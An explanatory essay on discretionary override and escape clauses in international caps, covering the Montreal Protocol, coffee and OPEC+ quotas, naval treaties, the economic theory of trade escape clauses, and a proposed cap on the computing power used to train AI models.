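# Discretionary override clauses in international production and capability caps

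## What is an override clause, and what kinds are there?

An override clause gives someone the power to let a state exceed a numerical limit in an international agreement while the agreement stays in force. Many agreements that limit how much states may produce, build or stockpile include one. Governments have agreed on such limits for oil, coffee, ozone-depleting chemicals and warships, and recent proposals would add the computing power used to train an AI system.

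The draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a simple override clause. The treaty would ban every AI training run above 10^24 FLOP. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many.) The same article would also let the treaty's technical body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's head considers safe. No state has signed the treaty.

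The figure of 10^24 FLOP is a *cap*, a numerical upper limit to which the parties agree. This cap is the same for everyone, but production caps often vary because states start from different levels. Each party's limit then depends on a *baseline*, a reference quantity from its own past. For methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* sets developing countries' baseline at their average yearly consumption and production from 1995 to 1998. The same rules exclude whatever a country uses for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. This is a *standing exemption*, which the parties fixed in advance for a named use, so a country can rely on it without further approval. The AI draft requires someone to make a decision, and the authority to do so, when held by a council, commission or official, is a *release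 power*.

A *threshold adjustment* raises or lowers the cap itself for everyone. The parties to the ozone treaty make such changes jointly, based on assessments that the treaty requires, as the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* record. An *objection procedure* frees a party from a new limit if it objects within a set time, which is ninety days under the whaling convention of 1946. Unlike a veto, which blocks the new limit for everyone, an objection leaves it binding on everyone except the objector.

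### The five choices

The drafters of an override clause must settle who decides whether to use it, what triggers it, how far it relaxes the cap, how long it lasts, and what the party using it must pay or prove.

Some override clauses let a party decide for itself. UNEP's *Decision IX/7*, from the UN Environment Programme's records of the ozone treaty, lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency by notifying the treaty's secretariat. For planned uses, the meeting of all the parties decides. The AI draft gives the decision to a technical body under a Director-General, with a check by an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. The effect of Council inaction depends on the type of decision. An authorisation for a larger training run stands unless a Council member vetoes it. The Director-General may also change the cap immediately where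 inaction would pose a security risk, but that change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

A trigger can be an event, a number on a published index, or a finding that someone must make. UNEP's *Decision IX/6* requires a finding, since a use of methyl bromide is "critical" only if going without it would cause significant market disruption and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. Words like "significant" and "feasible" are open to dispute, and the country that wants the exemption makes the first determination.

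The 20 tonnes limit the quantity allowed under the override itself. The AI draft sets no such limit on the runs that its technical body authorises. Permission to use a substance is also separate from permission to produce it. Under the parties' critical-use decision for 2006, which UNEP publishes, a country whose approved use exceeded its permitted production had to take the difference from existing stocks.

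How long a release lasts determines who must act. The user must argue again for a release that expires each year, while those who object to one that runs until revoked must seek its revocation.

A country that uses an override clause may only have to file paperwork. Countries with agreed critical uses had to report to the secretariat by 1 February on how they applied the criteria, according to a later decision in UNEP's records. After an emergency use, the secretariat and an expert panel evaluate what the country did, and the next meeting of the parties reviews it and may reconsider the 20-tonne figure. A clause can also impose a heavier consequence by letting rivals respond in kind, as the escalator clause in the naval treaties of the 1930s did.

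| Clause | Who decides | Trigger | How much | How long | What the user pays or proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC+ oil cuts of December 2018: exemption of Iran, Libya and Venezuela | Ministers of the producing countries, jointly | Sanctions or turmoil at home | No ceiling | Until ministers assign a quota | Nothing |
| International Coffee Agreement, 1980s: suspension of quotas | Nobody, once the price rule is in place | Indicator price stays above an agreed level | All export quotas | Until the price falls back | Nothing |
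| Ozone treaty: critical uses of methyl bromide (UNEP) | Meeting of the parties | No feasible alternative, and market disruption without the chemical | A listed quantity for each country | The years that the decision names | Reports, and evidence of research into alternatives |
| London Naval Treaty of 1930, Article 21: escalator clause | The party itself | Building by an outside power that affects the party's security | The increase that the party specifies | The life of the treaty | Notice with reasons; other parties may build in proportion |
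| Standard nuclear safeguards agreement, paragraph 14 | The state, by arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency | A military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel | No fixed quantity | While the material is in that use | A pledge not to make weapons with it, and a report of the total |
| Whaling convention of 1946, Article VIII: scientific permits | The party itself | Purposes of scientific research | The number that the party sets | As the party sets | A report to the whaling commission |
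| EU AI Act, Article 52 | European Commission | A developer's argument that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk | Relief from the extra duties for that model | No fixed term | Substantiated arguments |
| Draft AI treaty, Article IV (Scher and colleagues) | Technical body, subject to veto | An activity that the Director-General considers safe | No stated ceiling | No stated term | Oversight by the technical body |

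The nuclear and EU clauses are less closely related to the others because the nuclear clause lifts inspection and the EU clause lifts regulatory duties, rather than a limit on quantity. They belong here because their drafters faced the same five choices.

When a party decides for itself whether to use a clause, the last column matters a great deal. Using the naval clause strengthened the user's rivals too, while using the whaling clause required little more than a report. The naval clause also depended on whether new construction affected a party's security "in the opinion of that Party". Such wording raises the question of whether the clause is a *self-judging clause*, an exception for which the invoking party claims the sole right to decide whether the conditions are met. If a court or panel does examine the party's reasons, the *standard of review* is how closely it examines them.

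### Breach, withdrawal and amendment

A state that uses an override still complies with the agreement, whereas exceeding the cap without permission is a breach. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out general rules for how treaties begin, operate and end, provides the remedies. If the breach is material, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other parties may agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. Article 60 also allows any other party to suspend its own performance if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the rest. A cap among military or commercial rivals could well be a treaty of that kind, so a single serious excess might allow every other party to stop observing the cap.

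Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty must leave all of it, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. So a country that needs five per cent more than its quota has no general right to withdraw from just five per cent of the quota.

Amendment changes the treaty's text and requires the parties' agreement. Two parties may modify a treaty between themselves, but unless the treaty provides for this, Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prohibits it if the change would harm the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. A private agreement between two rivals to lift each other's caps would probably do both.

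An override leaves the text unchanged. Its closest equivalent in general international law is consent, which the International Law Commission (2007), the UN body that codifies international law, covers in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. When a state consents to conduct that would otherwise wrong it, the duty continues to exist but does not bind on that occasion. Under a multilateral cap, one state's consent does not excuse the conduct towards the others, so a state that wanted to exceed the cap would need consent from all of them. An override clause avoids this by having every party consent in advance, on conditions.

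### What general law supplies when the text is silent

Suppose a treaty has a cap but no override clause, and a party finds it cannot accept the cap. Under Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, it may withdraw at any time if all the parties consent. If any of them refuses and the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars the state from leaving unless it can show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give twelve months' notice.

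Twelve months may be a long time for a fast-moving technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for an AI treaty because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If the notice period were longer, a country outside the treaty could catch up before a member had the right to respond.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed, and the parties must not have foreseen it. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach brought about. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on an energy investment treaty, describes the rule as well-established customary law that states may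 invoke only in exceptional circumstances. Finke suggests that a compute cap might meet the test if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 not an easy fit, because that scenario is exactly what negotiators of such a treaty would discuss, and a change that the parties foresaw falls outside the article. Drafters who worry about an outside rival therefore have to write the worry into the text, as the naval powers did in 1930.

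The procedure is also slow, and a contested claim could easily take more than two years. The state must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another state objects, the parties have twelve months to find a solution, after which either side can start a conciliation that ends in a non-binding report.

A state can also plead necessity or force majeure under the law of state responsibility. Either plea leaves the treaty in force and excuses the breach for as long as the emergency lasts. The state must prove that the plea applies, and it may still owe compensation for the losses it causes.

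A state can plead necessity only if exceeding the cap is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other parties or of the international community. A state that contributed substantially to the situation cannot use the plea. Hungary pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice after it stopped work on a system of dams that a 1977 treaty obliged it to build. The Court accepted that the plea exists in customary law but rejected it on the facts, partly because Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. It also held that the invoking state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. In 1912 an arbitral tribunal rejected the Ottoman Empire's argument that financial trouble excused its late payment of a debt to Russia, finding it a manifest exaggeration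 that paying 6 million francs could have imperilled the empire's existence.

The plea faces two extra obstacles when it is applied to caps. The Commission regards it as unavailable when other lawful means exist, even if they are costlier or less convenient, and those means include cooperation through international organisations. If a treaty has a release procedure, a state that never tried it will therefore struggle to show that it had no other way. Some obligations also exclude necessity by implication, because the parties meant them to hold in abnormal situations of peril. Limits on weapons plausibly do so, and limits on dangerous AI might too.

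Force majeure is narrower still. It applies only when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible. A political or economic crisis that makes compliance harder does not qualify. Because a cap requires a state to refrain from something, it is hard to picture a force that would compel a government to pump more oil or train a larger model. The nearest case is perhaps output from territory the government has lost to insurgents, since the Commission accepts that such a loss of control can make compliance impossible.

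### Automatic and discretionary release

None of these routes gives a state a known quantity for a known time. The treaty itself has to provide that, and its drafters must choose whether the release happens automatically or requires someone's decision.

An automatic release depends on a date or a measurement. Once the coffee price had stayed above the agreed level, the release required no request from an exporter or decision by a council. The parties can still dispute the measurement, so they need a rule for how to count. Scher and colleagues count FLOP either as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format or as the total operations performed, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't shrink its total by switching formats.

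Whoever writes a fixed trigger must guess in advance which facts will matter. A price rule, for example, releases the same quotas whether a drought or a speculative rush has pushed the price up. Finke, who examines when an AI cap should rise or end, gives a fixed expiry date the top score for verifiability but points out that developers could spend the waiting period preparing to expand and lobbyists could organise around the date. A council of experts could instead look at the actual state of AI safety. But its members might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction quite differently from the governments that appointed them, and governments that expect this may be reluctant to sign.

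Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would hold for a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing it, and signatories would have a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This recommendation depends on ranking accuracy above verifiability, and that ranking assumes signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. States that fear AI less might well prefer a fixed date.

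## Why would parties that want a cap agree to an override?

Many economists argue that an override clause can make a cap last longer, even though it permits what the parties agreed to prevent. No world government enforces limits on states, so each party keeps to a cap only while doing so serves its interests better than breaking it, and events keep changing which is better. A war, an election or a jump in prices can make it very attractive to exceed the cap for a short time. Without an override, a party's only choices then are to comply or to break the agreement, and it may break one that it would have been glad to keep for another twenty years.

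Most of the formal work concerns trade, where the cap is a limit that a country has promised to keep its tariffs, or import taxes, within. Economists usually call the override an *escape clause*. Other models deal with central banks and with limits on taxes. None of these models was designed for weapons or computing power, so their general logic is more likely to apply to those fields than their exact results are.

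### Why a rigid cap breaks

Game theorists treat a cap without an enforcer as a repeated game. The same parties meet period after period, each sees what the other did, and one breach ends the cooperation for good. A party considering a breach weighs the immediate gain against the future cooperation it would lose. The *discount factor* measures how much it values future gains relative to present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today.

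*A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 1988; final version 1990) studies what happens when the immediate gain from cheating varies. In its model, two countries trade a single good. Their combined output is fixed, but each country's share of it varies randomly from period to period, so the volume of trade varies too. Both countries observe the volume and then choose their tariffs at the same time. An import tariff lowers the price that foreign sellers receive, so the importing country collects part of the revenue from foreigners, and it collects more when there is more trade. If V is the volume under free trade and β measures how strongly buyers respond to price, the one-period gain from cheating on free trade is V²/6β, so doubling the volume quadruples the gain.

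Free trade between two countries survives as long as the gain from cheating is no larger than the discounted value of future cooperation. Above a certain volume of trade, the gain is larger, but the countries can still avoid a trade war if both raise their tariffs somewhat. The higher tariffs reduce trade, and with it the gain from cheating, until each country again prefers to cooperate. Bagwell and Staiger saw a real example in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its safeguard rules let a country raise protection after unforeseen developments.

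In this model, both governments can see the surge, so neither has to prove a need, and the relaxation works much like the automatic release of coffee quotas. The countries need the relaxation only if they are fairly impatient or their threats are mild. If they are patient enough, meaning their discount factor is high enough, free trade survives even the largest surge.

The result depends on surges coming and going at random. If a boom today makes later booms more likely, future cooperation is also worth more, which may outweigh the temptation to cheat. Bagwell and Staiger accept that this could reverse their conclusion for very patient governments, but they think it unlikely in practice because governments tend to have short horizons.

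### Putting a price on the exception

The relaxation in Bagwell and Staiger's model carries no penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) added one. Its model has two identical countries whose governments care about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of a domestic firm. The weight that each government gives to profits changes at random with political pressure. Each government knows how much pressure it faces this period, but not how much the other faces, and neither knows what future pressure will be.

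In every period, each government can comply with the cap, exceed it and pay a cost k, or exceed it without paying. Paying allows cooperation to continue, while exceeding the cap without paying ends it forever. Let B be the government's gain from exceeding the cap in a given period, and let K be the cost at which it would be indifferent between paying and ending cooperation. The government complies if B is below both k and K. It exceeds the cap and pays if B is above k and k is no higher than K. It exceeds the cap without paying if B and k are both above K.

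Without the clause, cooperation lasts only if the discount factor is greater than

max B / (P − N + max B),

where P is a country's average payoff when both cooperate, N is its average payoff when neither does, and max B is the largest temptation that can ever arise. The worst possible period therefore sets the standard for the whole agreement. With the clause, Rosendorff and Milner show that cooperation is possible at any discount factor, provided that k is no higher than K. This is less impressive than it sounds. K falls as governments care less about the future, so the price has to fall with it, and governments will use a cheap clause often. Rosendorff and Milner themselves call such use a defection that the other side tolerates.

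If the penalty for using the clause is too low, governments exceed the cap so often that it limits very little. If it is too high, the agreement breaks at the first severe shock, just as it would without a clause. In the model, the two countries bargain over the penalty, k, before they start trading. Because they are identical, they agree on the penalty that makes the agreement most valuable, or on K if the ideal penalty would be higher. Real countries would disagree, because a government that is easily captured by lobbies would want a low penalty and one that can resist them would want a high one. Rosendorff and Milner leave that case to others.

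The cost k is a visible loss that a country accepts when it uses the override, to show that it means to return to the rules. The other country doesn't receive k, and the international institution only has to check that the user has taken the loss and tell everyone else. In GATT practice, by contrast, a country that invoked the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation.

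Governments invoked GATT's escape clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They imposed antidumping duties more than 2,000 times between 1970 and about 2000. Governments charge these duties on imports sold below fair value and owe no compensation for them. They also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits on their own sales. The WTO agreements, negotiated in the early 1990s, banned those limits and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape. Rosendorff and Milner read this as an attempt to fix an escape clause whose penalties had been too heavy.

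The counts fit Rosendorff and Milner's theory but don't isolate the effect of what a government must give up to use the escape clause, because the clause also required the strictest proof of injury. The economists Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa attribute the similar pattern in American filings to the lower chance of success. Rosendorff and Milner reply that success was rare because relief under the clause required the government to give up more. Whichever explanation is right, requiring parties to give something up for an override has little effect if they can get around the cap by giving up less.

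The penalty for an override can also fall on whoever decides to use it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) considers a government that wants low inflation but doesn't trust itself to deliver it. It appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Inflation falls, but the banker does too little when a shock hits output. So the government keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. Dismissal is worth the penalty only when a shock is extreme, and the banker, who knows this, gives way when one hits. The power to override thus changes the banker's behaviour even if the government never uses it, so a clause with no recorded uses may still be affecting how the parties behave.

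An override can also make the agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that parties bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. Rosendorff and Milner argue that an escape clause reduces this problem because its future use will change who gains what, and nobody knows who will have the next crisis. The parties therefore have less reason to fight over the original division.

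### A worked example

The following numbers are the author's own illustration, not taken from these models. Two parties agree on a cap, and each earns 1 per period while both comply. The discount factor is 0.9. Exceeding the cap earns a party an extra 2 in an ordinary period and an extra 10 in a crisis, and reduces the other party's earnings by 4. Each party independently has a one-in-ten chance of a crisis each period. Any breach ends the cap, and both parties earn nothing from the next period on.

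Suppose first that there is no override. A party that expects to earn 1 in every future period values those earnings at 9 in total (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). It would gain only 2 by breaking the cap in an ordinary period, so it obeys, but in a crisis it would gain 10, so it breaks the cap. At least one party has a crisis in 19 per cent of periods, so the cap lasts 5.3 periods on average.

While the cap stands, each party can expect 1.6 a period: the basic 1, plus a tenth of 10 from its own crises, minus a tenth of 4 from the other's. The cap survives any given period with a probability of 0.81. Its value V to each party at the start is then

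V = 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.81 × V, which gives V = 5.9.

Now suppose a party may exceed the cap for one period if it pays the other a price between 2 and 10, say 5. An ordinary gain of 2 doesn't cover the price, but a crisis gain of 10 does, so the parties use the clause only in crises. The payments cancel out on average because each party is as likely to receive one as to make one. The cap never ends, and 1.6 a period forever is worth 16.

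If both parties always obeyed the cap, each would get a payoff of only 10. Allowing the override gives both more in the long run, because exceeding the cap in a crisis raises the user's payoff by 10 and lowers the other party's by only 4. Lawyers call a similar idea efficient breach, the view that the law should sometimes let a party break a contract and pay damages.

At an override price of 1, both parties exceed the cap in every period, because even the ordinary gain of 2 is more than the price. Each averages 1 + 2.8 − 4 = −0.2 a period, where 2.8 is the average gain from exceeding the cap, and both would be better off with no cap at all.

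It also matters whether the price covers the harm. Two parties that face the same risks can accept a price of 3, since each will account for about half the uses. A party that never expects a crisis of its own would lose 1 at that price every time the other used the clause, so it would insist on at least 4.

### When one excess does too much harm

If the harm rises from 4 to 30 and everything else stays the same, the price would have to be 30 to compensate the other party. Nobody would pay 30 for a gain of 10, so the clause would go unused. Each party would also expect to lose 3 a period to the other's crises, which is more than the 2 it earns from the cap and its own crises together, so neither would have a reason to keep to the cap even in ordinary periods.

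Lowering the price doesn't save the cap. At a price of 5 the parties would use the clause only in crises, but each would still average −1 a period. Stronger enforcement would save it. If a breach also brought a sanction that reduced the offender's payoff by a little more than 1, the crisis gain of 10 would no longer outweigh the sanction plus the 9 lost in future payoffs. Both parties would then obey the cap, and it would be worth 10 to each.

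| Harm to the other party | Rule | What the parties do | Value of the cap to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No override | The first crisis ends the cap | 5.9 |
| 4 | Price between 2 and 10 | Exceed the cap only in crises | 16 |
| 4 | Price of 1 | Exceed the cap every period | −2 |
| 30 | Price of 30 | Never use the clause, and break the cap | The cap fails |
| 30 | Price of 5 | Exceed the cap only in crises | −10 |
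| 30 | No override, extra sanction above 1 | Obey | 10 |

An override stabilises a cap when a single excess does limited harm and the party that used the override can repair it. Too much oil on the market lowers the price for a while, and the country that pumped it can later cut its output by the same amount, as happens under oil producers' compensation plans. Other excesses last much longer. A developer that trains a model above a compute cap may be unable to withdraw it, because others can copy the model once they have it. If the resulting harm were large, the parties would need inspections and sanctions more than an override with better compensation terms.

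Rosendorff and Milner observe that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had no clause that let a party exceed the limits temporarily, though some allowed withdrawal after notice. They suggest that governments have less need of an escape in arms control than in trade because domestic pressure changes less suddenly. The pattern would also make sense if no payment could repair the harm from exceeding an arms limit, and there are too few treaties here to distinguish the two explanations. Arms treaties can still include an override, as the naval treaties of the 1930s did.

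### Price, proof and permission

A government can often claim a crisis more easily than its partners can check the claim, because it knows its own situation better than they do. Every party to a cap also has a reason to exaggerate, because it keeps the whole gain from exceeding the cap while others bear much of the harm. To discourage exaggerated claims, drafters can charge for the exception, ask for proof of need, or require someone else's permission.

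If an override has a price, nobody has to investigate why a party wants it. A party that pays 5 has shown that exceeding the cap is worth at least 5 to it. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so a rich state may pay for a convenience while a poor state in a real emergency can't afford to.

The penalty for using an override is also hard to tune if the only penalties available hurt everyone. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2019) models a government that is inclined to overspend and that alone can see how urgent its spending needs are. Society can deter overspending only with limited penalties that hurt both itself and the government. In the model, the best incentives impose either the maximum penalty or none. A cap whose only sanction is its own collapse has a shared penalty like this. That is a reason to have the party that uses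 the override pay the injured party instead, since the payment causes them no joint loss.

Proof is the subject of Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*. They assume that governments can't pay each other but can have a claim verified at a cost. A government acting alone would choose a tariff t that satisfies

t = θ(1 + t)/2 + ω(t).

Here θ is the extra weight the government gives to domestic producers, and ω is the country's power to push down the prices it pays foreigners. An ideal agreement would let tariffs respond to θ, which reflects pressure at home, but not to ω, which lets the country gain at foreigners' expense. But only the government knows θ until somebody investigates.

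Under Beshkar and Bond's solution, a government may set any tariff up to a cap without explanation, but may exceed the cap only if an investigation confirms that it needs to. A higher cap requires fewer investigations but gives the government more room to hurt other countries. The cap should therefore be generous for a country with little power over world prices, because its choices do foreigners little harm. A country with more power should have a tighter cap and be allowed to exceed it more often. Cheaper investigations also make a tighter cap worthwhile. Beshkar and Bond read WTO data as fitting their predictions about market power.

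This suggests that slack under the cap and an override above it are partly substitutes. Slack is very common in trade. In 2007, governments charged tariffs below the agreed maximum in 54 per cent of the product lines that Beshkar and Bond counted. Amador and Bagwell show that the best agreement can be a plain cap that governments sometimes stay below, with no escape clause. A loose cap with no override may therefore be as flexible as a tight cap with a generous one.

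Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, ask whether the same design works more generally. In their model, a principal sets the rules for an agent who knows more but always wants somewhat too much. If an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may do anything up to the threshold. If the threshold constrains the agent badly enough, the agent may request an audit and then do whatever the audit shows to be efficient.

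When audits are expensive, Halac and Yared find that the principal may instead prefer to audit only intermediate requests and let both small and very large ones through. A very large action can be so excessive that only an agent in serious need would want it, so the principal can infer the need from the request alone. This rule works only if the principal can commit to outcomes it knows are inefficient. Otherwise, the threshold with an escape clause is always best. A council of governments that decides case by case would probably struggle to make that commitment, so the threshold rule looks safer for a treaty.

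An audit should examine evidence that is hard for the claimant to manufacture. If political pressure can justify an override, lobbies have a reason to apply it. Import volumes or factory closures are therefore better evidence than a minister's report that voters are angry.

Under a permission rule, someone other than the override's user considers the request. *Optimal fiscal limits with overrides* (Coate and Milton, 2019) models a politician who sets taxes for a citizen and wants them higher than she does. The constitution's designer must set a tax limit before anyone fully knows what the citizen will want, but the politician may exceed the limit with her approval. Coate and Milton show that the citizen can be better off if the constitution also restricts overrides, even though they already require her consent.

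A likely reason is that the politician chooses what to propose. Suppose the limit is 100, the citizen now wants taxes of 110, and she dislikes taxes that are 10 too low as much as taxes that are 10 too high. She would prefer any figure between 100 and 120 to staying at 100. A politician who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer will ask for almost 120, which leaves her barely better off than with no override. If the constitution capped overrides at 10, she would get 110. A state that asks a treaty council for a release has the same advantage whenever the council can only accept or refuse. A ceiling on each release, such as the 20 tonnes for emergency uses of methyl bromide, limits how far the state can exploit this advantage.

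Earlier work by Coate on voter-approved spending limits is also relevant to how the cap is written. He found that limits on spending growth do better than limits that hold spending below a fixed share of the community's income.

Requiring permission creates another problem among states, because the parties that vote on a request are often the applicant's rivals. They may reject a request based on genuine need for their own advantage, or demand something unrelated in return for approval. A state that expects this will trust the clause less and may keep open the option of breaking the cap.

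### When the clause itself brings on the crisis

These models mostly treat crises as coming from outside. Obstfeld challenged that assumption in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1996, final version 1997). He studied the European Monetary System, in which governments promised to hold their exchange rates within agreed limits but could change the rates at a political cost. That cost plays the same role as Rosendorff and Milner's k, and in principle it should limit changes to real emergencies.

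However, people act on their guesses about whether the government will use the clause. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Higher wages raise unemployment, which makes devaluation more attractive to the government. A smaller shock is then enough to make the government accept the penalty and devalue, as the workers expected. If they had expected the rate to hold, it might well have held. The same clause can therefore lead to a good or bad outcome, depending on what people believe.

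The bad outcome can be far worse than a permanently fixed exchange rate, and Obstfeld points out that a switch to it can look like a sudden speculative attack. Even in periods when a country doesn't use the clause, the expectation of its use can keep unemployment and real interest rates too high.

Britain and Italy left the European exchange-rate mechanism in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner argue that countries under pressure left because the members had become less willing to allow changes in exchange rates. Obstfeld's reasoning suggests another possible explanation, which is that markets that know a government has a way out may attack its currency until the government uses it. The first explanation supports making an override easier to use, while the second supports making it harder to use or leaving it out. A drafter who gets the cause wrong could therefore make the next crisis worse.

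A cap among rivals could have the same problem if each party would exceed it mainly out of fear that the other is about to. Suppose, in the worked example, that a party that stays under the cap while the other exceeds it loses 10 instead of 4, and can recover 7 of that loss by exceeding the cap as well. With the price at 5, a party that expects the other to hold back won't exceed the cap in an ordinary period, because it would pay 5 to gain 2. But if each expects the other to exceed it, both would rather pay 5 to recover 7. Their payments cancel, and each ends up with −2 a period instead of 1. The price must be above 7 to prevent this in ordinary periods, but below 10 for a party in a real crisis to use the clause.

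## What have exemptions done to oil and coffee quotas?

Exemptions kept countries in the oil and coffee quota systems even when they could not or would not make cuts, and left most of the cutting to a few large producers. The oil quotas belong to OPEC+, a group of 21 countries that limit their output to support the price of crude. It combines the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which Saudi Arabia leads, with allies such as Russia, under a Declaration of Cooperation signed in December 2016. The coffee quotas came from a series of International Coffee Agreements and applied, with interruptions, from 1963 to 1989. Importing countries such as the United States also belonged to those agreements and helped enforce them.

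### How OPEC+ sets its targets

OPEC+ gives each country a production baseline, and ministers agree how far below it the country must produce. With a baseline of 4 million barrels a day and a cut of 10 per cent, the target is 3.6 million. For the same percentage cut, a country with a higher baseline has a higher target (Libnanews, *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*, 2026). Countries therefore argue over baselines even when they do not plan to increase production that year.

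The targets cover only crude oil, so they exclude condensates and natural gas liquids, light hydrocarbons that mostly come from gas production. According to OilReview's *IEA* (2025), a summary of a report by the International Energy Agency, these liquids will supply more than 60 per cent of the growth in the group's capacity between 2024 and 2030. A member that invests in gas can therefore sell more of these liquids without using any of its quota.

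Ministers can let a member produce more than the common rule would allow by exempting it from targets altogether or raising its baseline. A member can also reverse an extra cut it volunteered for, or pump too much and promise to pump less later.

### Exempt members

Iran, Libya and Venezuela currently have no targets. In February 2026 they pumped 5.7 million of the group's 42.4 million barrels a day, according to figures that Halabi, Itayim and Calik published for the energy news agency Argus Media.

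In 2017, rising output from exempt producers offset part of the cuts made by other oil producers. OPEC and its allies had agreed to cut about 1.8 million barrels a day, Hart Energy reported. Libya and Nigeria were exempt because conflict had already reduced their output, as The Star's *Opec oil output jumps to 2017 high on further Libya recovery* (2017) noted. Production in both countries then recovered. Nigeria had averaged 1.4 million barrels a day in the first quarter, according to CSIS's *OPEC, Saudi Arabia, and Sanctions Update* (2017), and by July it was pumping 1.81 million. Libya reached 990,000 in July, up 180,000 from June, as Oil Review Africa's *Platts OPEC July hits 2017 high of 32.8mn bpd on Libya recovery* (2017) reported.

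Those two increases add up to roughly 590,000 barrels a day, about a third of the cut that the whole group had promised. The true figure is higher, since S&P Global Platts' *OPEC Output Up 270,000 at 32.12 million b/d* (2017) shows that Libya's output was already climbing sharply in May. The exempt countries' recovery added more oil to the market than cheating by the 22 countries with limits, which together exceeded them by about 470,000 barrels a day, according to IEA figures that Zeynalova (2017) reported.

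It is harder to tell whether the recovery also caused cheating. The IEA's measure of OPEC compliance fell from 95 per cent in May to 75 per cent in July, while Libya and Nigeria were recovering, and DW's *OPEC pumps more oil* named Algeria, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates among the countries falling short. Countries that saw their own restraint benefit Libya may well have lost patience, but Gulf producers also burn more oil for air conditioning in summer. Oil Review Middle East's *Platts OPEC July hits 2017 high of 32.8mn bpd on Libya recovery* (2017) reported stronger compliance: members with quotas had delivered 114 per cent of their promised cuts on average since January, although OPEC as a whole was about 920,000 barrels a day above its nominal ceiling. Part of the difference is probably that a seven-month average hides a recent decline.

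OPEC remedied this by setting an end point for the exemption. Nigeria agreed in July 2017 to join the cuts once its output stabilised at 1.8 million barrels a day, and by March 2026 it had a target of 1.5 million. Iran, by contrast, had a quota in 2017, which it did not fill, and became exempt from the cuts of December 2018, when it was under sanctions. A quota above what a country can pump does not limit its output, so Iran's change of status mattered little until its output recovered. According to OilReview's summary, Iran and Venezuela together raised production by 530,000 barrels a day in 2024, while Saudi Arabia reduced its own by 480,000.

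### Cuts that the cutters can take back

OPEC+ has made three layers of cuts since 2022, which at their peak came to 5.85 million barrels a day, or about 5.5 per cent of world demand (Bousso, 2025, *Surging OPEC+ oil output leaves market with shrinking shock absorbers*). The first layer, of 2 million, covered most members. A smaller set of countries voluntarily added the other two, of 1.65 million and 2.2 million, in April and November 2023.

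The countries that made the voluntary cuts kept the power to reverse them. Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025) reproduces a statement in which eight of them reserved "full flexibility to continue pausing or reverse" what they had done. They met every month, and no other member had a vote. They began to reverse the cut of 2.2 million barrels a day in April 2025 and the cut of 1.65 million in October, then paused for the first quarter of 2026 because demand is weak in winter. Mint (2026) reports that both cuts had ended by September 2026, while the future of the 2022 cut was still undecided. Eight countries that each control their own cut can evidently act faster than the full group of ministers.

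Production doesn't always recover when a target is restored, however. Between April and August 2025 the eight delivered only about 75 per cent of the increases they had announced, according to Bousso. Some had less spare capacity than they claimed, and Iraq was holding back oil to make up for earlier overproduction.

The cuts were also very uneven. Saudi Arabia made most of them and built up as much as 3 million barrels a day of idle capacity. Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Kazakhstan exceeded their limits in 2024 by a combined 1.2 million barrels a day, according to OilReview's account of IEA figures. OPEC's own count for roughly the same period is about 300,000 barrels a day, so even the size of a breach depends heavily on who estimates the output.

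### Overproduce now, repay later

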